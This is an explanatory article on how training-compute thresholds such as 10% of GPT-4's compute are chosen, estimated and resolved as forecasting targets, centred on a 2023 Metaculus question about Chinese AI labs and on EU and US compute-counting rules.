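# Training-compute thresholds as forecasting targets: how milestones such as 10% of GPT-4's compute are chosen, estimated and resolved

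## Training compute and the question about 10% of GPT-4

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters use it as a milestone by fixing an amount, often a fraction or a multiple of the compute used to train a well-known model, and trying to predict when a developer will first exceed it. On 30 May 2023, Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from the public, opened the question *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model*. Its full title sets the threshold at 2.1E+24 FLOPs and describes that amount as "~10% of GPT-4". OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March.

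Forecasters spread their probability over dates up to 1 January 2026 and could leave some for later dates. Fourteen people took part (another version of the page counts 13). Their combined forecast had a median of 3 July 2024. The middle half of the probability ran from 29 February to 5 November 2024, and 1.5% fell after 1 January 2026. Metaculus had planned to keep the question open until 31 December 2025 but resolved it early, with 28 May 2024 as the answer.

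So the median was 36 days too late, and the answer fell well inside the middle half of the forecast. That looks good, but Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of only 1.0, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. The score builds up daily over a question's life, so a forecast can end with a close median and still score poorly. The question also drew only 14 forecasters. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a yes-or-no question that opened and resolved on the same dates as this one, drew 136, who gave it 83% before it resolved Yes.

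### What the number counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, in which a computer multiplies or adds two numbers. This plain definition opens AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview with the director of the research organisation Epoch AI. "Floating point" is the format in which computers usually store decimal numbers. A FLOP count measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. Hardware makers often write FLOP/s as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the plural "FLOPs" in the Metaculus title.

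The "E+24" is scientific notation for "times ten to the power of 24", so 2.1E+24 (or 2.1e24) is 2.1 trillion trillion operations. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, which forecasters call an order of magnitude. The GPT-4 figure behind the title is 2.1e25, one order of magnitude above the threshold. People who study AI competition also use orders of magnitude to describe roughly how close developers are. For example, in a report on a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, Metaculus counted a developer as at the forefront of transformative AI if it had carried out a training run within one order of magnitude of the run that produced the technology.

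Nvidia's V100, an older data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI training, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database. At that speed, one V100 would need about 530 years to perform 2.1e24 operations. Large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of peak, because chips wait for memory and for each other. Ten thousand V100s at 30% of peak would finish in about 65 days. By 2025, newer facilities were much faster; Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put the monthly capacity of a single site at over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's, or over 200 at the 10% line.

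The operations come mostly from one repetitive task. A language model is a very large set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the longest phase for models of GPT-4's generation, the model predicts the next token in a document, a program measures the error, and the parameters shift slightly to reduce it. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. For a standard language model that reads its data once, this gives a rule of thumb:

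training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Records* uses Meta's Llama 2-70B as its worked example. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 7e10 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP, which is 40% of the threshold in the Metaculus question. It was the largest Llama model that Meta released in July 2023, seven weeks after the question opened, and it would not have qualified even if a Chinese lab had built it.

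Post-training follows pre-training and turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the model for answers people prefer. Post-training uses compute, as do the many trial runs before the final one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses "training compute" to mean only the final training run. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A threshold on training compute therefore doesn't cover all the compute a lab uses to produce a model.

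### Why forecasters track it

The usual reason is that bigger training runs have made better models. Epoch puts this flatly in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*: more compute, power and data have consistently improved performance. A more precise version appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). There OpenAI describes fitting a curve of the form

$L(C) = aC^b + c$

to a series of small models. *C* is training compute, and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from the fit, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. None of the small models had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without looking at partial results, and the curve accurately gave the final loss. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on most of HumanEval,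 a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

This is good evidence that compute matters, but it has limits. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict, and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group of HumanEval problems. More importantly for a question about China, all the models on the loss curve used OpenAI's training methods. A lab with different data and methods has a different curve, so two labs using the same compute may not produce equally good models.

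Compute is still worth forecasting for its own sake, because many Chinese developers lack it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with less compute can try to compensate with more efficient methods, but the answer to a question about training compute depends only on whether a Chinese lab can gather enough chips for long enough and chooses to use them on one model.

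### How a forecasting question works

A question of this type needs a threshold, a deadline or range of dates, resolution criteria (the written rules for settling it), and someone to apply them. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to define their terms, name authoritative sources, deal with edge cases in advance, and provide a fallback if a source disappears. It also recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, in which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria were met.

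A compute threshold does fairly well on Tetlock's clairvoyance test because a count of operations is a fact about the world, whereas a clairvoyant asked "Will China catch up in AI?" would have to ask what catching up means. The clairvoyant would still need to know which organisations count as Chinese labs and whether post-training counts towards the total. The larger difficulty is that the people who resolve these questions need the count, and often only the developer knows it. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and nobody can reconstruct an undisclosed training run in that time. Question writers therefore have a strong practical reason to rely on estimates that others have already made.

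The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* is a more recent yes-or-no question, with a threshold of 1e27 FLOP and a deadline of 1 June 2027. At launch, RAND cited Epoch's estimate that the largest model so far, xAI's Grok 4, had taken 5e26 FLOP to train. Grok 4's estimated compute is about 240 times the threshold in the 2023 question about China.

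Only administrators can resolve a public question on Metaculus, though for a few especially important ones they follow the judgement of a named person or panel, called a "resolution council". According to the Metaculus FAQ, the resolution criteria take precedence over any background text. For a "when" question, the answer is the date on which the criteria were met, even if the administrators decide later. If the criteria determine only the day, the time defaults to noon UTC, which would explain why the China question's result is "28 May 2024 12:00".

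A date question can resolve to a date inside the range or to "later than the upper bound". It can also end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, because reports conflict or the information never appears. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the criteria failed to cover what happened or one of the question's assumptions did not hold. Nobody receives a score in either case. Annulment was new when the China question opened; before April 2023, Metaculus used Ambiguous for both.

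Compute questions can run into both unclear facts and broken assumptions. The facts are unclear if a developer publishes nothing and credible estimates fall on either side of the threshold. An assumption breaks if the criteria depend on one dataset and its maintainers change their method. Metaculus lists this kind of change among the assumptions that question writers tend to leave unstated. When a source becomes defunct or inadequate, the administrators try to find an equivalent, unless the criteria forbid it.

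A question can be annulled even when forecasters are confident of the answer. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 1e26 FLOP and a deadline of the start of 2026. Its 32 forecasters gave it a 90% probability, but Metaculus annulled it on 20 January 2025. Replacing compute with a measure that developers publish does not necessarily prevent annulment either. *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and OpenAI had already published GPT-4's score of 86.4%. Sixty-four people made forecasts, but Metaculus annulled the question in September 2025.

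### The Epoch database and the missing figure for GPT-4

The estimates that question writers lean on come mostly from Epoch's public dataset of AI models. It began as the data behind a report, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and now runs from 1950 to the present. Anyone can download it free. Epoch AI's *AI models*, the dataset's main page, describes some useful subsets. "Large-scale" models are those above 1e23 FLOP, a fixed line. "Frontier" models are those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, a line that rises over time. (A field in the database itself uses the top five.)

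Epoch's staff use the developer's published compute figure where there is one. Otherwise they estimate compute from the model's size and training data, from the chips and training time, or, when little else is available, from test scores. Often they have too little information to make an estimate. In late November 2026, only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database (38%) had a training-compute figure. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. A model could therefore cross a threshold well before the database shows it, which matters for questions that ask *when* the crossing happened.

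Each record also has an uncertainty grade, which Epoch AI defines as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative record.

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. It cited competition and safety for withholding that figure and details of the model's size and hardware. Its report includes graphs with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can therefore see what fraction of GPT-4's compute each test model used, but not the absolute amount. Epoch AI's estimate rests on secondhand reporting about the chips and the length of the run. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives the estimate in round numbers, as "likely around 2e25 FLOP".

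Taken at face value, a factor of 31 either side of 2.1e25 puts GPT-4's compute between 6.8e23 and 6.5e26. The threshold in the Metaculus question would be about three times GPT-4's compute at the low end of that range and 0.3% of it at the high end. The "~10%" in the question's title is therefore less certain than it looks, though the range probably overstates the uncertainty, because one grade covers a record's compute, parameter count and dataset size and reflects whichever is least certain.

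The question's title sets the threshold at a fixed number, 2.1e24, and gives the comparison with GPT-4 in brackets. A better estimate of GPT-4's compute would change how the threshold compares with GPT-4, but not the threshold itself. An error in the estimate for a Chinese model is more serious, because it can put that model on the wrong side of the threshold.

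## Choosing the reference model, the fraction and the developers covered

The title of the 2023 China question combines a reference model (GPT-4), a fraction of its compute (about a tenth) and a class of developers (Chinese AI labs). Writers of similar questions chose differently on each.

### The reference model

GPT-4 was an easy choice in May 2023. It was two months old and well known, and its training had probably used more compute than any earlier model's. In the background to its 1e27 question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative says that leading models have exceeded 1e25 FLOP since at least GPT-4's release. *Long list of AI questions*, which its authors recommended to the funder Open Philanthropy, also uses GPT-4 as a benchmark, with entries on the first training run 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

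GPT-4 is famous, but its training compute is not well measured. The hardware figures behind the estimate come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives them as around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. The ten-day range alone changes the compute estimate by about 11%, and uncertainty about how fully the chips were used adds to that.

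The question could have used Google's PaLM as the reference model instead. Google disclosed in 2022 that PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives a training compute of 6 × 5.4e11 × 7.8e11 = 2.5e24 FLOP. Asking when a Chinese lab would match PaLM would have set nearly the same threshold as a tenth of GPT-4's compute, without relying on a leak. But PaLM was much less famous than GPT-4, and the comparison would have meant little to most forecasters.

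A company's newest flagship makes a worse reference than a named model such as GPT-4, because its training compute can fall from one release to the next. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold tied to "OpenAI's latest flagship" would have fallen when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to go back to using more. Even "GPT-4" is slightly ambiguous, because OpenAI reused the name for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and did not publish training compute for any of the three. Stating the threshold as a number in the question removes the ambiguity.

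### Why a tenth

The question's title states the comparison with GPT-4, but the reason for choosing a tenth has to be inferred. The best clue is dschwarz and will_aldred's question about a "Frontier AI lab" in China, which opened and resolved on the same days as the GPT-4 question. A related Metaculus question, reproduced in Mantic's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing*, lists the Frontier Labs as of 28 April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It adds that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them if they increased their training compute about tenfold.

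Meta's largest Llama model at the time had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.5e23 FLOP. Ten times that is 5.5e24 FLOP, well above a tenth of GPT-4's compute but well below the full amount. So whoever drew up the list seems to have put the frontier about one order of magnitude below GPT-4, and the 10% question looks like a numerical version of the same idea. This is a guess based on dates and arithmetic, and a different definition of the frontier could fit the same facts.

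Whatever the writers' reasons for choosing a tenth, it worked well in practice because a moderate error in the reference estimate doesn't change the basic comparison. If GPT-4's true compute were double the estimate, 2.1e24 FLOP would be 5% of it, which is still roughly an order of magnitude behind. With the same error, a threshold meant to be 80% of GPT-4's compute would really be 40%, which would substantially change the claim about how close China had come.

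A tenth of GPT-4's training compute is also a recognisable milestone because it is close to the compute used for GPT-3.5, a version of which powered the first ChatGPT in November 2022. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, puts GPT-3.5 at 2.6e24 FLOP. The 10% threshold is about 80% of that figure, so a Chinese lab that crossed it would have been training at close to the scale OpenAI had reached in 2022.

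The 10% threshold also gave the question a convenient time horizon. At 1% of GPT-4's compute, or 2.1e23, there would have been nothing to forecast, because Tsinghua University's GLM-130B had already passed that level in 2022 (130 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens come to 3.1e23). A threshold at 100% might not have resolved for years. At 10%, forecasters' median date was about 13 months after the question opened, soon enough for them to learn from the result.

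The main weakness of a threshold set at a tenth of GPT-4's compute is that a lab can reach it while falling further behind the leader. If the leader multiplies its compute by five in a year and a Chinese lab triples its own, the Chinese lab may well cross 2.1e24 FLOP that year. But the ratio of the leader's compute to the Chinese lab's would have grown by two-thirds, so it would be wrong to read the crossing as a sign that China is catching up.

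Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asks how many months will pass before a Chinese actor does the same, which is a more direct measure of the gap. Fourteen people gave a median of 11.6 months, with the middle half of the forecast between 6.6 and 16.1. By Epoch's estimates, the first model above 1e26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Counting from then, the median falls around February 2026 and the middle half runs from September 2025 to June 2026. A lag in months is easy to interpret, but measuring it requires dating two crossings, and an error in either estimate changes the answer.

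A gap in training compute is better measured as a ratio than as a difference. One Metaculus question covers the difference in training FLOP, on 1 January 2030, between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. The median forecast among its 24 forecasters was 2.6e25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training compute. If the leading model used 1e27 FLOP, a gap that small would put the follower at 97% of the leader's compute, while a follower at a tenth of the leader's compute would be 9e26 FLOP behind. The forecasters may have expected near-parity, but it seems at least as likely that some anchored on the sizes of models they already knew. A question about the ratio would have made that mistake harder to make.

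### Steps above GPT-4, round numbers and legal lines

Questions about the distant future usually set thresholds above GPT-4's compute. Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* (2024) covers models that the general public can download, and it stays open until 2050. A companion question covers release in any form. Its medians, which Metaculus displayed beside Lawrence's benchmark question, were May 2029 for four orders of magnitude above GPT-4 (2.1e29 FLOP, against 2.1e25 for GPT-4), June 2032 for six and March 2034 for eight.

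Errors in the reference estimate matter little at that distance. If Epoch revised GPT-4 from 2.1e25 to 3e25 FLOP, the threshold four orders of magnitude above it would move from 2.1e29 to 3e29. With frontier training compute growing about fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach the higher threshold under three months later, a small difference in a forecast of several years. The drawback of such distant thresholds is that forecasters who answered in 2024 get no feedback on this one until about 2029 if the median is right.

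A threshold set at a round number, such as 1e26 or 1e27 FLOP, needs no reference model, so nobody has to estimate GPT-4's compute to decide whether another model reached it. But round numbers mean little to most readers, so question writers tend to add a comparison with a known model. Metaculus's question about the lag between Western and Chinese actors describes 1e26 as "~5x GPT-4" (4.8 times, on the usual estimate). The question opened in June 2023, four months before the US government first used 1e26 in a rule, so its writers probably chose the figure because it is round.

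RAND gave more background for its 1e27 threshold, writing when the question opened in September 2025 that some recent models had probably passed 1e26. The next power of ten, 1e27, was then twice Grok 4's estimated compute. RAND may have considered that a sensible target for the following 20 months, but it did not explain why it preferred 1e27 to, say, 2e27.

A round-number threshold is awkward when an important model lands almost exactly on it. According to Internazionale, OpenAI used nearly 1e27 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship. That is just below a threshold of 1e27, but the uncertainty in such an estimate is far larger than the shortfall, so a small revision by Epoch could put the model above it. A question writer in 2025 could not have foreseen this case, but choosing a threshold well away from any model already known at least avoids having the problem from the start.

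Governments have also set thresholds in FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses two of them as its main examples. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the developer. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold.

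US rules based on 1e26 have been less stable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that level, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that the Biden administration issued that month, used 1e26 to identify "controlled models". The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those rules. California then adopted the same number in SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026.

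A legal threshold is attractive as a forecasting target because a developer that crosses it has to file reports or run tests, which may lead to an official record. But a question that depends on the law can fail if the law is revoked. The clearest case is the Metaculus question on whether the US government would "deem" a model to have used 1e26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled it on the day Trump revoked the order, very likely because of the revocation. Grok 3 came out the next month. If the question had been only about whether someone would train a model with 1e26 FLOP before 2026, it could have resolved Yes based on Epoch's estimate of Grok 3's training compute. Question writers who want the legal number for its practical importance can use it and leave the government's decision out of the resolution criteria.

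### Fixed and moving lines

The China question's threshold is a fixed number. If it had instead been defined as "10% of Epoch's current estimate for GPT-4", a revision of that estimate to 5e25 FLOP would have raised the threshold to 5e24. A Chinese model trained with 3.8e24 FLOP would have met the threshold before the revision but not after it. A fixed number prevents this and is almost certainly the right choice for a question about a date.

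The meaning of a fixed threshold changes as the largest training runs grow. In 2023, the threshold of 2.1e24 FLOP was one order of magnitude below the leading model's compute. In a September 2026 version of its summary of findings, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and the threshold is only 0.4% of that run's estimated compute.

GPT-6 Astra is probably larger. A New York Times article of 15 October 2026 gives an estimate of nearly 1e27 FLOP, and Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, says the newspaper's numbers are based on Epoch's estimates. Internazionale puts GPT-6 Astra at more than 50 million times GPT-1's 1.8e19 FLOP, or more than 9e26. On these figures, the 10% line is between 0.21% and 0.23% of the largest estimated run.

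Public reports about the hardware allow a rough check of the 1e27 figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training lasted 90 to 120 days. To reach 1e27 operations in that time, 100,000 chips would each have to average 9.6e14 to 1.3e15 useful operations per second. Chips of that generation peak at roughly 2.5e15 in 16-bit arithmetic, so this is 39–51% of peak, close to the usual range for large runs. The figure is therefore plausible, although the check is not independent if Epoch started from the same chip count.

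The table compares the thresholds with GPT-4 and with these two larger models, taking GPT-6 Astra as a round 1e27.

| Threshold | FLOP | Against GPT-4 (2.1e25) | Against Grok 4 (5e26) | Against GPT-6 Astra (about 1e27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 China question | 2.1e24 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| Former US federal rules, California's SB 53 | 1e26 | 4.8 times | 20% | 10% |
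| RAND question | 1e27 | 48 times | 2 times | about equal |
| Four orders of magnitude above GPT-4 | 2.1e29 | 10,000 times | 420 times | 210 times |

A writer who wanted to repeat the 2023 question today, with the threshold again a tenth of the leader's compute, would choose about 1e26.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run makes that adjustment automatically. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. If that run is GPT-4, the threshold is 2.1e24 FLOP, the same as in the China question. It rises to 5e25 FLOP with Grok 4 and about 1e26 FLOP with GPT-6 Astra.

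Epoch says it tracks the number of models near the frontier because the count is easy to interpret, has historical data and has a large effect on its projections. These reasons don't explain why "near" should mean within a tenth of the leader's compute. *Long list of AI questions* uses a hundredth instead, defining a "leading lab" as one that has, within the last two years, carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time. The choice between these two powers of ten looks like a convention.

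Thresholds that move with the frontier suit a regulator or researcher who wants to keep watching a small group at the frontier. Epoch's median projection for 2030 is 11 new models near the frontier, compared with 235 above a fixed threshold of 1e26 FLOP. Epoch concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to deal with many models or keep raising it. Kumar and Manning likewise compare absolute thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which rise with the largest training run.

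A moving threshold creates a new problem for a forecasting question, because someone has to know the size of the largest run. In September 2026, Epoch's summary implied a 10% threshold of 5e25 FLOP. A month later, the New York Times figures implied one of almost 1e26 FLOP. A Chinese model trained with 7e25 FLOP would have been near the frontier on the first figure but not on the second. A lab can also fall below a moving threshold because a competitor finished a larger run, so the question writer has to specify when to measure the largest run. *Long list of AI questions* compares each run with the largest at the time it took place, so a later, larger run elsewhere doesn't disqualify it.

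### Whose models count

A question about "Chinese" models can mean models trained by Chinese companies or models trained in China. These definitions give different answers when a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips abroad. That model would naturally count as the work of a Chinese lab, but not for Mantic's question *Before January 1, 2027, will any media report a machine learning training*, which covers runs above 1e26 FLOP that take place in China. The location version is more useful for judging whether export controls keep advanced chips out of the country, while the company version is more useful for judging what Chinese companies can build using chips anywhere. The location version is harder to resolve because developers often don't say where they trained a model, and Mantic's criteria require a media report that gives both the place and a clear calculation of the FLOP.

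Writers can also group developers by political system, which made a large difference to the resolution date here. PeterWildeford's *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (2023) opened four weeks before the China version and resolved Yes on 6 September 2023, almost nine months before the China version did. That day, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 3.8e24 FLOP, or 18% of GPT-4's, so it probably settled the question.

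In September 2023, a model from the United Arab Emirates would also have cleared the 2.1e24 threshold, had that question covered all non-democracies. A reader who took the wider class as a stand-in for China would have wrongly concluded that China had reached the threshold. The wider class is useful for some purposes, such as studying AI and authoritarian government, but the question writer then needs an index of democracy or a list of countries to settle disputes.

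RAND took a more mechanical approach. Its 1e27 question has separate answers for US and non-US entities, and it points forecasters to filters on the country field in Epoch's database. The US filter requires the field to be "exactly" the United States, and the non-US filter excludes any model whose field mentions the United States. These filters are quick to apply and leave little to judgement, but a model that Epoch lists under both the United States and another country, as could happen with a partnership, passes neither. A careful question writer would also settle in advance how to classify Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London.

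The non-US class is also very broad. A French or British model could resolve the question Yes as easily as a Chinese one, so a Yes would be little evidence about China in particular. Narrowing the class to one country makes the answer more informative, but it leaves fewer candidates and makes the result depend more on how well outsiders follow that country's developers. For *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI staff separately searched two China-focused leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, for large Chinese models that scored above others known to have used just under 1e25 FLOP. A Chinese model that was missing from those leaderboards, or scored poorly for its size, could have exceeded 1e25 FLOP without being found in that search.

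## Defining a qualifying training run

A single word can change how a compute question resolves. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) set a threshold on model size and resolved Yes in March 2022. A similar Metaculus question adds the word "dense", meaning that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Forecasters gave that one a 15% chance.

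At least three words in the title of the 2023 China question need the same care: "Chinese", "train" and "model". Suppose a Chinese lab spends 1.5e24 FLOP on pre-training and 3e23 on post-training. To get more training text, it has a 250-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens, which takes 5e23 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token, and keeps the best tenth. Failed runs and small experiments use another 1e24. Whether the lab has reached 2.1e24 FLOP depends on which of this computation counts.

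| What counts | Total FLOP | Reaches 2.1e24? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.5e24 | No |
| Pre-training and post-training | 1.8e24 | No |
| Both, plus generating the text the lab kept | 1.85e24 | No |
| Both, plus generating all the text | 2.3e24 | Yes |
| Everything, including failed runs and experiments | 3.3e24 | Yes |

### Which work counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain some of the most detailed public rules for counting training compute. They set out how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act and are not legally binding. To check a model against the Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, a developer adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (model-written training data), even samples the developer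 discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100. Under this rule, the hypothetical lab has used 2.3e24 FLOP, which exceeds the 10% threshold.

If the lab had published its trillion tokens, its model would not cross the threshold. The Commission does not count compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. It also excludes evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. Developers need not count the training of a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, or of the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

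Defining training compute "as the European Commission does" would be ambiguous because the Commission's guidelines use two definitions. The broad count applies only to the 1e25 threshold. For models below it, "training compute" means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Generating text beforehand probably doesn't qualify, so the hypothetical lab's total would be 1.8e24 on the narrow definition and 2.3e24 on the broad one. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer could correctly report 2.3e24 for a model that used 1.6e24.

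*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended excluding all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. It argued that a company that makes its own data should not face a higher count than one that gets the same data from outside, and that an auditor probably could not tell which text in a dataset came from a model. The proposal conflicts with the AI Act's preamble, which explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, as the study acknowledged. A forecasting question doesn't have to follow the Act, and the study's rule is more practical for one because outsiders rarely learn how much text a lab generated and discarded.

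Some generated data is much harder to separate from training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took 5.4e13 FLOP per move, while training the network on the result took 1e11, so counting only the parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the compute. They would count the self-play, because the games depended on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training a different model. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, since the model writes many attempts and learns from their scores. A clause that includes post-training should therefore specify whether it covers generating those attempts.

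Whether to count post-training compute matters more than it used to. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues roughly estimated that supervised fine-tuning took 3.5e23 FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8e25 used in pre-training. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, post-training made up around 20% of total compute. With that split, a lab could reach a total of 2.1e24 FLOP with only 1.7e24 of pre-training. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, which is reasonable for legal thresholds a factor of ten apart, but a model can easily land within 20% of a forecasting threshold.

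Epoch AI includes pre-training in a model's main compute figure and records fine-tuning in a separate column. It counts training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or clearly used a pre-trained model in a distinct phase. The RAND Forecasting Initiative tells forecasters to sort Epoch's data by the main column, so a model with 9e26 FLOP in that column and 2e26 under fine-tuning would appear to miss RAND's 1e27 threshold, although the two phases together exceed it. GPT-6 Astra's estimate is just under 1e27, so if that figure leaves out any post-training, including it could put the model over the threshold.

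There is more agreement about failed runs and experiments. In about 2019, forecasters working on some early Metaculus questions about compute growth settled on counting only the training of one particular system, leaving out architecture search (automated trials of different designs) and hyperparameter tuning (trials of settings such as how fast the parameters change). Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues made broadly the same choice six years later. The exclusion is still worth stating in the criteria, because reports about a company's chips often cover everything the chips did over several months, including work that never went into the final model.

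### Counting the operations

Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single "multiply-add". Epoch counts this as two FLOP, as manufacturers usually do when reporting chip speeds, and the early Metaculus questions used the same convention. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took roughly 3e24 FLOP to train. If each multiply-add counted as one operation, the total would be roughly 1.5e24, which is below the 10% threshold.

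Numerical precision could cause an error of the same size. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in an 8-bit format, and chips can typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Counting each 8-bit operation as half an operation could again lower the estimate for V3 to about 1.5e24. Epoch and the Commission both count every operation equally, regardless of precision. Erben and colleagues supported this approach, arguing that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions.

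Forecasters had already noticed in 2019 that if operations at every precision count equally, moving to lower precision raises FLOP counts without any new chips. Equal counting is still the better rule, because the alternative requires a table of weights that nobody has agreed on. Epoch also counts integer operations for older models that relied on them, although a strict reader could object that these aren't "floating-point".

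More unusual designs need a further decision about how to count compute. BitNet, for example, is an experimental type of model that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. For such models, Erben and colleagues recommended counting the operations actually performed, and suggested that the multiplier in the usual rule of thumb could fall from 6 to as low as 0.16. A forecasting question should not adopt 0.16, because they derived it from the energy each operation uses rather than from the number of operations.

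Developers also repeat some calculations to save memory. A chip can discard the intermediate results of a forward pass through the model and recompute them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the compute from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight, so a training run that takes 1.7e24 FLOP without the repetition would take almost 2.3e24 with it. The Commission excludes the repeated work, which makes sense because it doesn't improve the trained model.

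### Inherited models and new versions

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. Anyone could download Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, for example, which took about 3.8e24 FLOP to train. A Chinese lab could have fine-tuned it for a day in September 2023 and released the result under its own name. If inherited compute counted, that lab would have passed the 10% threshold almost nine months before Metaculus resolved the China question.

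Epoch AI counts the compute used to pre-train a model's base model. This makes sense for a database of models, because R1's abilities depend on the training of V3. Taking V3's 3e24 FLOP as 80% of the total puts R1 at about 3.75e24 FLOP, of which post-training accounts for 7.5e23. But if the question is what Chinese labs can do, the same convention would credit a Chinese lab with compute used in Abu Dhabi whenever it built on a model trained there.

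EU rules address the related problem of when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute, so a lab would have to add about 1.3e24 FLOP to Falcon 180B to pass it. A forecasting question that used this test would credit the lab with a 5.1e24 FLOP model when the lab had supplied only a quarter of the compute. It is simpler to count only compute that the named developer used itself or paid for, including on its own earlier models.

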